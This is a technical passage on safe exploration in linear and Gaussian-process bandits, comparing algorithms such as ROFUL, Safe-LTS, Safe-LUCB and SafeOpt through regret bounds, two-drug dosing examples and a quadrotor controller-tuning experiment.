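therefore gives a certified action. If the confidence bounds hold, this smaller action has a score of at least

α(θ·x* + (κ − 1)w(x*)) = α(θ·x* + 2S w(x*)/b).

The true reward θ·x* is at most S because x* has length at most 1. The added term is therefore at least θ·x* · 2w(x*)/b, which is exactly enough to offset the scaling by α. The scaled-down action then scores at least θ·x*, and so does the action the algorithm plays. Optimism holds again, even though the algorithm may not be able to play the best action itself.

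In the example, θ = (0.8, 0.9) has a length of about 1.2. If the user sets S = 1.25, κ is 6. Half a dose of drug 2 then scores (0.9 + 6 × 0.5)/2 = 1.95, well above drug 1's score, so the algorithm starts to learn about drug 2.

With this choice of κ, the regret in round t is at most (1 + κ)w(x_t). Large margins cannot recur often, because each play in a poorly explored direction increases V in that direction and so reduces later margins. Summing over all rounds gives a total regret of order d√T, ignoring logarithms, for fixed S and b. The corresponding upper-confidence-bound algorithm without a safety constraint has regret of the same order.

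### Safe Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can replace the explicit bonus with randomness. It draws a random reward vector around its estimate, with more variation in poorly explored directions, and plays the action that would be best if that vector were the true one. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) restricts this choice to the certified set and calls the result Safe-LTS. To make up for the restriction, Safe-LTS enlarges the random variation by the factor 1 + 2S/b (for actions of length at most 1). The paper proves that, in each round, the chosen action then appears at least as good as x* really is with at least a fixed probability. This happens often enough to give a regret of order d^(3/2)√T, a factor of √d more than the bound for the enlarged bonus.

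Safe-LTS needs less computation than methods that choose the certified action with the highest upper bound on reward. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, explain that finding this action is NP-hard in general. The usual approximation solves 2d easier optimisation problems per round instead, but it adds a factor of √d to the regret bound, so the bound is no longer better than that of Safe-LTS. Safe-LTS solves only one such problem per round. Gangrade and Saligrama's own method, COLTS, also randomises the estimated costs to reduce the computation per round further.

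Moradipari and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds with actions described by four numbers. Averaged over 20 random problems, the regret of Safe-LTS grew at about the same rate as that of ordinary Thompson sampling given the full safe set. Safe-LTS consistently outperformed plain optimism within the certified set. Its regret fell further when they reduced the whole factor 1 + 2S/b steadily to zero over the run, but they have no proof for this version.

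The enlarged bonus did better than Safe-LTS in many random problems, but in one chosen problem its regret appeared to grow faster than √T. Hutchinson and colleagues have since proved that the enlarged bonus has √T regret when κ = 1 + 2S/b. The results from one problem over 10,000 rounds do not contradict this proof, because the bound contains large constants.

### ROFUL: choose a direction, then scale back

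The factor κ is fixed in advance from worst-case limits, so it stays large even when the data show that the problem is easy. Hutchinson and colleagues propose ROFUL (Restrained Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty for Linear bandits), an algorithm that does not use κ. They observe that the best safe action always goes as far as is safe in its direction, because a longer action in the same direction would earn more. The main choice is therefore which direction to take. In each round, ROFUL takes the following steps.

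1. It updates the estimates of θ and a, and from them the certified and possibly safe sets.
2. It finds the action x̃ in the possibly safe set with the highest upper bound on reward, θ̂·x + w(x).
3. It multiplies x̃ by the largest factor γ between 0 and 1 for which either the data or the limit on the length of a certify the result.
4. It plays γx̃ and observes the reward and cost.

In the worked case with V = diag(100, 4), suppose x̃ is a full dose of drug 2. This is possibly safe, because the lower bound on its cost is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. From the data alone, we can certify 0.417 of a dose as safe. The assumption that a has length at most 1 lets us certify 0.5, so ROFUL gives half a dose.

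ROFUL also avoids the problem that plain optimism runs into. In that example, a full dose of drug 2 is possibly safe, and its reward has an upper bound of 1.4, compared with 0.8 for drug 1. ROFUL chooses drug 2 and scales it back to half a dose. As results come in, the margin shrinks and the certified dose rises.

This learning lowers the reward at first, because half a dose of drug 2 has an expected reward of only 0.45, while drug 1 would give 0.8. If β stays at 2 and the estimates stay exact, it takes about 1,500 patients for the dose of drug 2 to grow large enough to outperform drug 1, and about 5,000 to make up for the earlier losses. The enlarged bonus leads to the same doses here. In a trial with a few hundred patients, plain optimism would collect more reward than either method, despite its worse long-run regret.

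### ROFUL's regret and the role of star-convexity

Every safe action is possibly safe as long as the confidence bounds hold, so x* is always among the options in step 2. The upper bound on the reward of x̃ is therefore at least θ·x*, with no need for an enlarged bonus. What remains is the loss from scaling back. Since x̃ is possibly safe, the lower bound on its cost is at most b, and the upper bound is at most b + 2w(x̃). ROFUL can therefore keep at least a fraction b/(b + 2w(x̃)) of the action, which approaches 1 as the margin shrinks. Hutchinson and colleagues combine these losses into the bound

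R_T ≤ (2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b) · β_T · √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, together with safety in every round. Since β_T itself grows as √d, the regret is of order d√T/b, ignoring logarithms. The result still holds if the available actions and the limit change from round to round, for instance because patients differ.

The argument requires the scaled-down action to be available, which star-convexity around the seed action guarantees. Linearity guarantees that cost falls in proportion along the line from x̃ to zero. The action set doesn't have to be convex, so ROFUL also works when a patient may take either drug but not both. It doesn't work for the car at the intersection, because no scaled-down version of accelerating hard is acceptable. The enlarged bonus requires the same condition, because its proof uses a scaled-down version of x*.

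The division by b reflects how much room the seed action leaves for exploration. The seed action here has zero cost, so its safety gap is b. Pacchiano and colleagues study a seed action with any known cost c₀ below the limit and known reward r₀, in a set that is star-convex around it. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, their regret bound is of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(b − c₀)) · d√T.

With a limit of 0.5, a seed action with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4 gives a leading factor of 6. Reducing its cost to 0.2 lowers the factor to about 2.7. Gangrade and Saligrama note that regret bounds for algorithms that must stay safe in every round necessarily grow as the safety gap shrinks.

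### When one direction is clearly best

ROFUL can do better when one direction is clearly best. Let Δ be the reward of x* minus the highest reward of any safe action in another direction. In the example with drugs 1 and 2, Δ is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that when Δ is positive, ROFUL chooses a wrong direction at most d²/(b²Δ²) times, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

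An algorithm that knows Δ can use this result to identify the best direction by running ROFUL until it has played one direction more times than the bound allows for all the wrong directions combined. That direction must be the best, and the algorithm then only has to learn how far to go along it. The regret is of order d²/(b²Δ) + √T/b, so for large T the dominant term no longer depends on d. The same approach works with the enlarged bonus.

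However, the bound may be informative only for very long runs. In the two-drug example, with β = 2 and a horizon of one million patients, the full bound on the number of wrong choices exceeds two million, which is more than the number of patients. Δ is also zero in many problems. If the algorithm can vary the direction in arbitrarily small steps, as in an ordinary convex region with two or more dimensions, some safe actions in neighbouring directions have rewards arbitrarily close to the best. The result is therefore useful mainly when the set has only a few directions, such as a short list of drugs with adjustable doses. For such sets, a related algorithm, Safe-PE, has a regret bound of order √(dT).

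### Which remedy works better

The two regret bounds differ only in their leading factors, which are 2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b for ROFUL and 2(S + b)/b for the enlarged bonus. ROFUL's is smaller when

S − ‖θ‖ > S_a − b,

that is, when the user has greatly overestimated the possible length of θ but the limit b is close to S_a. In the two-drug example with S = 1.25, the factor is about 8.8 for ROFUL and 7 for the enlarged bonus. If the user had less prior knowledge and set S = 3, the enlarged bonus would have a factor of 14, while ROFUL's would stay at 8.8.

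Hutchinson and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with two-dimensional actions. In each trial they drew ten random directions, a random reward vector and a random cost vector, and gave the algorithms only an upper bound of √2 on the length of each vector. They ran 30 trials of 50,000 rounds with the limit b between 0.25 and 1, and 30 trials of 100,000 rounds with b between 0.05 and 0.25. With the larger limits, ROFUL had lower regret on average. With the smaller limits, average regret was similar, but it varied less from trial to trial for the method with the enlarged bonus.

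These results agree with the comparison of the bounds, in which a larger b favours ROFUL, but they cover only two dimensions and an exactly linear cost. Both algorithms can also choose an action by checking each of the ten directions in turn, which is impossible in a continuous region. There, the difficulty of the optimisation may matter more than the difference in regret, and a method such as Safe-LTS may be more practical despite its weaker bound.

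## The first safe actions and the length of the opening phase

A safe algorithm has to choose its first action before it has any data. ROFUL and the method with the enlarged bonus start near the zero dose and learn while they pursue reward, so they need no opening phase. Other methods begin with many rounds that only gather data, using actions known to be safe. The length of this phase depends largely on how far the first safe actions let the algorithm explore.

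### Where the first safe actions come from

One source of seed actions is existing practice. If a hospital already uses a treatment whose cost c₀ is known to be below the limit b, that treatment can serve as the seed action, with a slack of b − c₀. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) set a minimum on reward instead of a limit on cost, and call the slack an exploration budget. They need only a lower bound on the existing treatment's reward, as long as that bound is above the minimum.

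A known limit S on the length of the unknown cost vector lets the learner identify more safe actions. Every permitted action within a distance of (b − c₀)/S of the seed action is safe, because a step of length s changes a linear cost by at most S·s. In the two-drug trial of the previous section, where S is 1, this made up to half a dose safe in any direction. If the user sets S too low, the calculated region may contain unsafe actions.

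The third source is a null action, such as giving no drug or posting no advert, which is always safe but may provide no information. In the linear model, playing the zero vector leaves the data matrix V unchanged, so an algorithm that gives only the zero dose learns nothing about either drug. It has to start from the null action and move to other actions. When actions are combinations of items, a small enough combination can also serve as a safe starting point.

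These starting points lead to the same mathematics. Roknilamouki and colleagues assume a seed action with zero cost, and note that if its cost is c₀ instead, the algorithm can subtract c₀ from every cost and from the limit b.

### Why the algorithm needs a known safe action

Suppose that exactly one of two treatments is safe and nobody knows which. The algorithm has no data in the first round, so its probability of choosing each treatment is the same whichever one is safe. In at least one of the two cases, its first choice has at least a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe. So no algorithm can guarantee a failure probability of at most 5 per cent, even for a single round.

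Roknilamouki and colleagues report a more general result for limits that apply in every round, which they attribute to *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023). A safe algorithm needs at least one known safe action in every situation it may face to achieve sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per round tends to zero.

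In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situation comes next. A safe first step may lead to a situation where every option is unsafe, so Shi and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows a safe course of action from start to finish. They consider this realistic because existing strategies or earlier trials can supply one, though its rewards may be low.

A seed action is necessary, but it helps only if its results give information about other actions, which was not the case for the three unrelated drugs.

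### Safe-LUCB: random safe actions, then optimism

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, observes the reward of each action but never its cost. It can still estimate costs from the rewards because the model assumes that the cost of action x is θ·(Bx), where θ is the unknown reward vector and B is a known matrix. In a power grid, for example, customers' unknown response to prices could determine both the revenue and the load on each line, with B describing the network. However, the algorithm cannot detect an error in B without cost measurements.

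The algorithm works as follows.

1. For T′ rounds, it plays random actions from the region where ‖Bx‖ ≤ b/S. These are all safe because θ has length at most S.
2. It then estimates θ by regularised least squares and computes the confidence ellipsoid.
3. It certifies the actions that stay within the limit for every vector in the ellipsoid.
4. It plays the certified action with the highest upper bound on reward, observes the result and returns to step 2.

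Steps 2 to 4 are the plain optimism that can get stuck on an inferior drug. To find the cause, Amani and colleagues split the regret in each round into two parts. If u_t is the upper bound on the reward of the chosen action x_t, then

θ·x* − θ·x_t = (u_t − θ·x_t) + (θ·x* − u_t).

The first part reflects uncertainty about the chosen action and is at most twice that action's margin. The second part, which Amani and colleagues call the regret of safety, can be positive only while x* is not certified. It was 0.1 for every patient in the earlier example, where the algorithm kept choosing the well-studied drug. The opening phase is meant to remove the regret of safety by gathering enough data to certify x*.

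### The least explored direction sets the length

Nobody knows beforehand in which direction x* lies, so the opening phase has to explore all of them. The smallest eigenvalue of V, written λ_min(V), measures how much data the algorithm has in the least explored direction. For V = diag(100, 4), it is 4, the entry for the less studied drug. If every action has length at most L, the margin on the cost of any action is at most

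‖B‖Lβ / √λ_min(V),

where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can lengthen a vector.

It is hard to prove that λ_min(V) will grow under optimistic play, because optimistic play may neglect some directions and each choice depends on earlier results. Drawing actions independently at random avoids this difficulty. New data can never reduce λ_min(V), so the precision gained in the opening phase is not lost later.

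Let Δ be the safety gap of the best safe action, that is, the limit b minus the true cost of x*. The upper bound on the cost of x* exceeds the true cost by at most twice the margin. The algorithm can therefore certify x* once

λ_min(V) ≥ (2‖B‖Lβ/Δ)².

Each random action adds information in every direction on average. Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x xᵀ, which is the average amount added in the least explored direction. Amani and colleagues prove that λ_min(V) is at least λ + λ₋T′/2 after T′ rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, if T′ is at least (8L²/λ₋) log(d/δ). Combining the two conditions gives the length of the opening phase:

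**T′ = 8L²‖B‖²β² / (λ₋Δ²) − 2λ/λ₋**,

with β taken at the end of the run.

The same argument applies with ‖B‖ = 1 if the algorithm observes the costs directly, as in the two-drug trial. Suppose each patient in the opening phase receives half a dose of one drug, chosen by a coin toss. Each drug then contributes 0.5² half the time, so λ₋ = 0.125. For a run of 100,000 patients, with δ = 0.05 and a noise standard deviation of about 0.37, β ≈ 3. With L = λ = 1 and Δ = 0.2, λ_min(V) must reach 900, and the formula gives an opening phase of 14,384 patients. With Δ = 0.1 it gives 57,584, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the length.

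About half of these patients are needed only to allow for unlucky random draws. If the algorithm strictly alternated the two drugs, λ_min(V) would reach 900 after 7,192 patients. The slack of the seed action has a larger effect. If the seed action's cost were 0.4 instead of 0, the algorithm could safely move only 0.1 away from it, λ₋ would fall to 0.005, and the opening phase for Δ = 0.2 would grow to about 360,000 patients. Sample sizes like these are possible for a large website but not for an early clinical trial.

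If the user knows Δ and it is positive, Safe-LUCB has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The opening phase adds only about log T to this, because its length depends on T only through β².

However, a positive Δ rules out many of the problems in which safety matters most. Suppose the action set is convex, rewards are linear, and x* costs strictly less than the limit. If some unsafe action had a higher reward, a small step from x* towards it would be safe and earn more than x*, which is impossible because x* is the best safe action. A positive gap therefore means that x* would be the best action even without the cost limit. In a finite list of actions, the gap can be positive even when the limit excludes actions with higher rewards, because the list may contain no action just inside the limit.

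### When the gap is zero or unknown

If Δ is zero, no finite opening phase is guaranteed to certify x*. The algorithm can still certify a scaled-down version of x*, and the loss from scaling down shrinks as λ_min(V) grows. After an opening phase of T′ rounds, the regret of safety is at most of order 1/√T′ per round, or T/√T′ in total. The opening phase itself costs at most an amount proportional to T′. These two costs are of the same order when T′ grows as T^(2/3), so Amani and colleagues set

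T₀ = (‖B‖LβT / (b√(2λ₋)))^(2/3),

which gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for any gap, so the user does not need to know Δ.

For short runs, this choice can be better than the formula for a known gap. The table below applies the paper's regret bounds to the two-drug trial with β = 3 and b = 0.5. The bounds are pessimistic because they allow a loss of up to 2 per round in the opening phase.

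| Opening phase | Length for 100,000 patients | Regret bound for 100,000 patients | Regret bound for 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a known gap of 0.2 | 14,384 | about 36,000 | about 59,000 |
| Based on a known gap of 0.1 | 57,584 | about 119,000 | about 141,000 |
| No knowledge of the gap | about 11,300 | about 70,000 | about 330,000 |

With a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 patients, certifying x* takes more than half of the run, so starting optimistic play earlier is better. With a million patients, the longer opening phase is worthwhile.

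Amani and colleagues also propose GSLUCB (generalised Safe-LUCB), which estimates the gap Δ during the opening phase. In each round, it computes a lower confidence bound on Δ and, if the bound is positive, the opening length for a gap of that size. It ends the opening phase once it has played that many rounds or T₀ rounds, whichever comes first.

A general way to bound the gap is to find the best safe action for every vector in the confidence ellipsoid and take the smallest gap among them. This can be a hard optimisation problem, but Amani and colleagues give a tractable version for a finite list of actions. In their tests on 20 random problems, each with 15 four-dimensional actions, GSLUCB did much better than Safe-LUCB with an opening phase of length T₀, and came close to a version given the true gap. The paper does not prove a separate regret bound for GSLUCB, but its worst-case regret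 is of the same order as that of Safe-LUCB with a zero gap.

In 2019, it was not known whether T^(2/3) could be improved when the gap is zero. For algorithms that observe the cost, ROFUL and the enlarged bonus have since achieved √T without knowing Δ, so the slower rate comes from Safe-LUCB's method rather than from the cost limit.

### Skipping the opening phase

To test whether the opening phase is necessary, Amani and colleagues ran Safe-LUCB with and without it on a problem with two-dimensional actions and 100,000 rounds. The formula gave an opening phase of 1,054 rounds, about 1 per cent of the run. When optimistic play began after this phase, the certified set contained the best action, a corner of the square action set. When the algorithm skipped the phase, the certified set still excluded that corner after 50,000 rounds, and regret grew much faster.

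The gap in this problem was very large, since the paper's parameters give the best action a cost of about −2.26 against a limit of 0.9. Plain optimism can therefore fail even when the best action is far from the limit. This single problem was chosen to illustrate the failure, so it does not show how often the failure happens.

### Mixing exploration into a safe action

Instead of exploring only at the start, an algorithm can return to safe exploration whenever its data are too thin. Khezeli and Bitar do this in SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), which must keep the expected reward above a minimum in every round. When it needs more data, it plays the mixture

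(1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × random action.

The weight ρ is small enough that even the worst random action cannot lower the reward by more than the exploration budget. In the simulation, the baseline had a reward of 2.24 and the minimum was 80 per cent of that, which left a budget of 0.448. The actions formed a disc of radius 1 and the reward vector had length at most 1, so replacing one action with another could lower the reward by at most 2. The largest safe weight was therefore 0.448/2 = 0.224.

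If SEGE finds an action whose lower bound on reward is at least as high as the baseline's known lower bound, it explores around that action instead of the baseline. In rounds when it isn't exploring, it plays the action with the highest estimated reward, provided that this action's lower bound is above the minimum and λ_min(V) is at least a constant times √t. This greedy choice gives no bonus for uncertainty, so deliberate exploration has to come from the mixtures, whose number can grow as √T. Khezeli and Bitar prove that the expected regret is at most of order √T log T, but only for ellipsoidal action sets.

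In 250 simulated runs, SEGE stayed above the minimum in every round, while Kazerouni and colleagues' conservative algorithm, which protects only the running total, fell below it early on. SEGE's regret rose faster at first, then slowed as SEGE needed fewer mixtures.

SCLTS (Stage-wise Conservative Linear Thompson Sampling), the algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, needs far fewer mixtures in long runs. Thompson sampling explores by itself, so SCLTS plays the mixtures only until λ_min(V) is large enough to certify the best action, and the required value grows with log t instead of √t. In one simulation, the baseline reward was 0.5 and the minimum was 0.4. Each mixture gave a reward of about 0.475, about 5 per cent less than the baseline.

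Strict requirements still make this exploration slow. If the user will give up only a fraction α of the baseline reward, the weight on the random action is proportional to α. The information from a mixture is proportional to the square of that weight, and a smaller α can also require more precise estimates. In the worst case, where the baseline may already be optimal, the bound on the number of mixtures grows as 1/α⁴, so halving α makes the bound about 16 times as large.

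The same idea can replace the fixed opening phase of Safe-LUCB. In another algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues, the safe action is zero, so each mixture is a random action in the region known to be safe. The algorithm checks λ_min(V) in every round and switches to optimism when it is high enough to certify x*. In the two-drug trial with a gap of 0.2, it would usually switch after a little over 7,200 coin-toss patients instead of 14,384. However, the required value depends on Δ, so the user still has to know a positive lower bound on the gap.

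Several learners can also share the exploration. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies a network of N agents that all play the same action and exchange their results with their neighbours. The agents use the same kind of mixture as SCLTS. Averaging N results reduces the noise, and the main term of the regret bound falls by a factor of √N, apart from the cost of communication. The safe mixtures add only a lower-order term.

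In the simulations, the estimation error after 1,000 rounds fell from 0.00326 with one agent to 0.00106 with ten, close to the predicted factor of √10. It fell only to 0.00055 with 100 agents and 0.00052 with 1,000. More agents may also do little to shorten the period of safe mixtures, because only the noise term in the formula for β shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows. With the simulation settings, the other terms make up about 98 per cent of β even for a single agent.

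The requirement applies to the average reward across the network. If the agents were hospitals with different patients, a treatment could meet the minimum on average and still fall below it at one hospital.

### Abstaining when errors have no upper limit

The methods so far assume a known limit on how much harm a small step can do. *Learning When Not to Learn* considers a system that faces a new input in every round and can either act or abstain. Abstaining earns zero and reveals nothing. Acting earns at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The system is given that acting is beneficial for one familiar input and that the expected reward of acting differs between any two inputs by at most ℓ times the distance between them.

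The paper proves that if the average distance of inputs from the familiar input is infinite, then an algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward function, whatever it does later.

Always having a safe option does not guarantee that learning is possible either. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds, and acting either earns 1 every time or loses ℓT − 1 every time. An algorithm that never acts has regret T in the first case, and one that acts even once has regret of at least ℓT − 1 in the second. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

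When inputs come from a fixed distribution, the paper's algorithm abstains on every input farther than about log T from the familiar one. It divides the closer inputs into small cells and acts in each cell until the data show that acting there is harmful. For inputs described by n numbers, its regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, plus the expected number of rounds with distant inputs. The exponent is 2/3 when n = 1 but rises to 11/12 when n = 10, which makes learning very slow.

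This algorithm also acts on nearby inputs before it knows that doing so is safe. Its losses on those inputs are bounded, but the bound grows with log T. It avoids catastrophic errors but not ordinary bad ones, so it would not satisfy a per-round limit on expected cost. To meet such a limit, it would have to start with inputs where acting is known to be safe and expand from there.

### When a separate opening phase is worth having

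If the algorithm observes costs and can scale any action back towards the seed action, a separate opening phase is usually unnecessary. ROFUL explores only directions that may still contain the best action, whereas a random opening phase also tries directions that are clearly poor. The difference matters most in short runs. A trial with a few hundred patients could not complete any of the opening phases calculated above.

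An opening phase is more useful when safe exploration loses little reward, for example when actions near the seed action earn almost as much as the best one, or when the run is long enough to recover the loss. It can also help when the action set prevents scaling back. Roknilamouki and colleagues use an opening phase for sets that are not star-convex, such as the car's options at the intersection.

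Existing data can shorten the opening phase if they come from varied actions, because they add to V in the same way as new results. Records of a single treatment do not help, however many patients they cover, because they leave λ_min(V) unchanged when there are two or more dimensions. It is better to end the opening phase when λ_min(V) is large enough than after a fixed number of rounds, which must be set high enough to allow for unlucky draws that may not occur.

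## Expanding the safe region when cost is smooth but not linear

A linear model lets an algorithm certify actions as safe even when they are far from any it has tried, but many costs are not linear. A drug's toxicity, for example, may rise slowly at low doses and steeply at high ones. A weaker assumption is that similar actions have similar costs. The algorithm can then certify only actions close to those it has tried, so it has to try actions near the edge of the certified set before it can expand the set further.

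### A limit on the slope

The simplest form of this assumption is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the cost can change. If c(x) is the expected cost of action x, the bound requires

|c(x) − c(x′)| ≤ ℓ‖x − x′‖

for any two actions, where ℓ is a constant that the user has to supply. If U_t(x) is the upper confidence bound on the cost of x, the cost of x′ is at most U_t(x) + ℓ‖x − x′‖. The algorithm can certify x′ if this sum is within the limit b.

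Suppose the actions are numbers between 0 and 1, b is 0.5 and ℓ is 1. After several trials of action 0.2, the upper bound on its cost is 0.35. This leaves room for a rise of 0.15, so the algorithm can certify every action up to 0.35. Suppose also that the true cost rises by only 0.5 per unit. The algorithm repeats each action until the upper bound is 0.02 above the true cost. If it always moves to the edge of the certified set, the next two steps are as follows.

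| Action tried | Upper bound on cost | Room below the limit | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| 0.425 | 0.4625 | 0.0375 | 0.4625 |

Each step is half as long as the one before. The algorithm approaches 0.5 but never passes it, although actions up to 0.54 are safe. To get closer to 0.54, it would have to measure costs more precisely than 0.02.

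The choice of ℓ matters as much as the data. With ℓ = 2, the first step would be only 0.075 long. With ℓ = 0.4, which is below the true slope, the algorithm would certify actions up to 0.575, where the true cost is about 0.52.

### Safe regions that the algorithm cannot reach

Suppose the cost in this example keeps rising to 0.6 at action 0.74 and then falls to 0.34 at action 1. Actions between 0.54 and 0.84 are unsafe, but those above 0.84 are safe, and one of them may have the highest reward. An algorithm that starts at 0.2 can never use the slope limit to certify that the actions above 0.84 are safe.

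To see why, let z be an unsafe action and x a safe one to its left. Since c(z) is above b, the slope limit implies that c(x) + ℓ|x − z| is also above b. Any action beyond z is further from x, so its bound is above b too. More data cannot change this, because the bound already uses the true cost of x.

In two or more dimensions, the algorithm may be able to go around an unsafe region through safe actions. A second seed action on the far side also lets it explore the safe actions there. Gaps in the action set itself are different, because the algorithm can cross them with a long enough step.

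Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore judge a safe algorithm against the best action it could reach. To find the reachable actions, they start with the seed actions and add every action that the slope limit would certify as safe if the costs of the actions already included were known to within ε. They repeat this until nothing more can be added. In the example, with ε = 0.02, the reachable region extends from 0 to 0.5.

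### Gaussian process models

The slope limit extends each upper bound to nearby actions but does not combine the results of different actions. A Gaussian process does this by treating the unknown costs as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the costs of two actions are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s₀² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2h²)),

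where s₀ is the standard deviation of the cost before any data, and h is the length-scale, the distance over which costs remain similar. After n trials, the model's mean and variance for the cost of x are

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(C − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

m is the mean before any data, C lists the observed costs, and σ² is the noise variance. K contains the kernel values between pairs of tried actions, and k(x) contains those between x and each tried action. The algorithm certifies x as safe if μ(x) + βs(x) ≤ b, where β sets the width of the confidence bounds.

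Suppose m = 0.5, s₀ = 0.2, h = 0.3 and β = 2. The only data point is an average cost of 0.31 at action 0.2, with a standard error of 0.02.

| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.312 | 0.020 | 0.352 |
| 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.068 | 0.457 |
| 0.4 | 0.349 | 0.121 | 0.591 |
| 0.6 | 0.423 | 0.183 | 0.788 |

Further from the data, the mean returns to 0.5 and the uncertainty grows. With the limit at 0.5, the model certifies actions up to about 0.33. If the user had set h to 0.6, the model would certify actions up to about 0.46 from the same data. The length-scale therefore controls how far the safe region extends, much as the slope limit does, and the user has to choose it too.

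Berkenkamp and colleagues use a result that makes the bounds hold for all actions and rounds together, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

B is a known limit on how irregular the cost function is, measured by a norm that depends on the kernel. γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about the function. This result holds even if the cost function is not random. In practice, users often set β to a constant such as 2, which weakens the guarantee.

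The linear model is a special case of the Gaussian process model. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) point out in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that a Gaussian process with the kernel x·x′ gives the same estimates as regularised least squares. That kernel relates distant actions to each other, whereas most kernels for smooth functions relate only nearby ones.

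### How SafeOpt chooses an action

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in 2015. In their version, an action is safe if its reward stays above a threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to separate safety constraints as SafeOpt-MC. With a single limit on cost, each round has the following steps.

1. The algorithm updates the confidence bounds on reward and cost. It keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the certified set never shrinks.
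2. It certifies every action x′ for which some already certified action x satisfies U_t(x) + ℓ‖x − x′‖ ≤ b.
3. It finds the possible optima, which are the certified actions whose upper bound on reward is at least as high as the best lower bound on reward in the certified set.
4. It finds the expanders, which are the certified actions that could help to certify a new one. An action x is an expander if L_t(x) + ℓ‖x − x′‖ < b for some uncertified x′, where L_t(x) is the lower bound on its cost.
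5. Among the possible optima and expanders, it plays the action with the widest confidence interval for either reward or cost.

Suppose the available actions are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the algorithm has certified the first three. The limit is still 0.5 and ℓ is 1, so an action is an expander if the lower bound on its cost, plus its distance from 0.4, is below 0.5.

| Action | Bounds on reward | Bounds on cost | Possible optimum? | Expander? |
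|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.34 | No | No (0.52) |
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.35 | Yes | No (0.51) |
| 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.45 | No | Yes (0.38) |

SafeOpt plays action 0.3 because its cost interval is 0.17 wide, while the widest interval for action 0.2 is only 0.06. Action 0.3 is certain to earn less than action 0.2, so an algorithm that searched only for the best certified action would not play it. But if the cost of action 0.3 turns out to be low, SafeOpt can certify action 0.4, which may be better than both. SafeOpt excludes action 0.1, whose cost is also quite uncertain, because measuring it could neither reveal a better action nor certify a new one.

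With several constraints, SafeOpt-MC certifies an action only if the action meets all of them. The evidence for each constraint can come from a different action that has already been tried.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt-MC never plays an unsafe action and eventually identifies an action whose reward is within ε of the best in the reachable region. The number of rounds n is sufficient if

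n / (β²γ) ≥ 8(R + 1) / (ε² log(1 + 1/σ²)),

where R is the number of actions that the algorithm could reach if it knew the costs exactly. The proof shows that after enough rounds, either the certified set grows or every remaining interval is narrower than ε. R appears because the set might grow by only one action at a time. With 1,000 reachable actions, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is already about 170,000. The bound shows that the search ends, but it is far too pessimistic for planning an experiment.

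The guarantee also concerns only the final recommendation. It does not limit the reward lost while SafeOpt plays expanders such as action 0.3.

### Tuning a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran the first test of SafeOpt on a real robot, using it to tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone. Each action was a pair of gains, which set how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and its velocity. In each trial, the drone had to move one metre, and the score combined its errors and control effort over five seconds.

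The algorithm chose from 10,000 pairs of gains, including some certain to cause a crash. It started from a stable pair that performed poorly. The safety threshold was meant to rule out gains that performed much worse than this pair. If the threshold had equalled the starting performance, the algorithm could not have taken a first step.

This version of SafeOpt had no separate slope limit and certified gains directly from the Gaussian process, with β = 2. The length-scale was 0.05, which is short compared with the range of 0.7 over which each gain could vary. The first trials stayed close to the starting gains. Later trials spread out to expand the certified set, and the last ones clustered around the best gains found.

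None of the 30 experiments fell below the threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth. A standard method without safety constraints would have started with a pair of gains that makes the drone unstable. However, 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to roughly 10 per cent per trial.

A later experiment, from the 2016 paper, shows why it matters to measure the right cost. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a nonlinear controller to minimise position error, and at first defined safety only as a minimum performance. The algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings, which tracked the target well but amplified measurement noise. The drone crashed, and they stopped the experiment.

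They then limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, since fast rotation signals dangerous oscillation. With this limit, the algorithm stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous settings. The best controller used more damping instead of reacting more aggressively. The crash therefore happened mainly because the safety requirement was inadequate, and better confidence bounds would not have fixed that.

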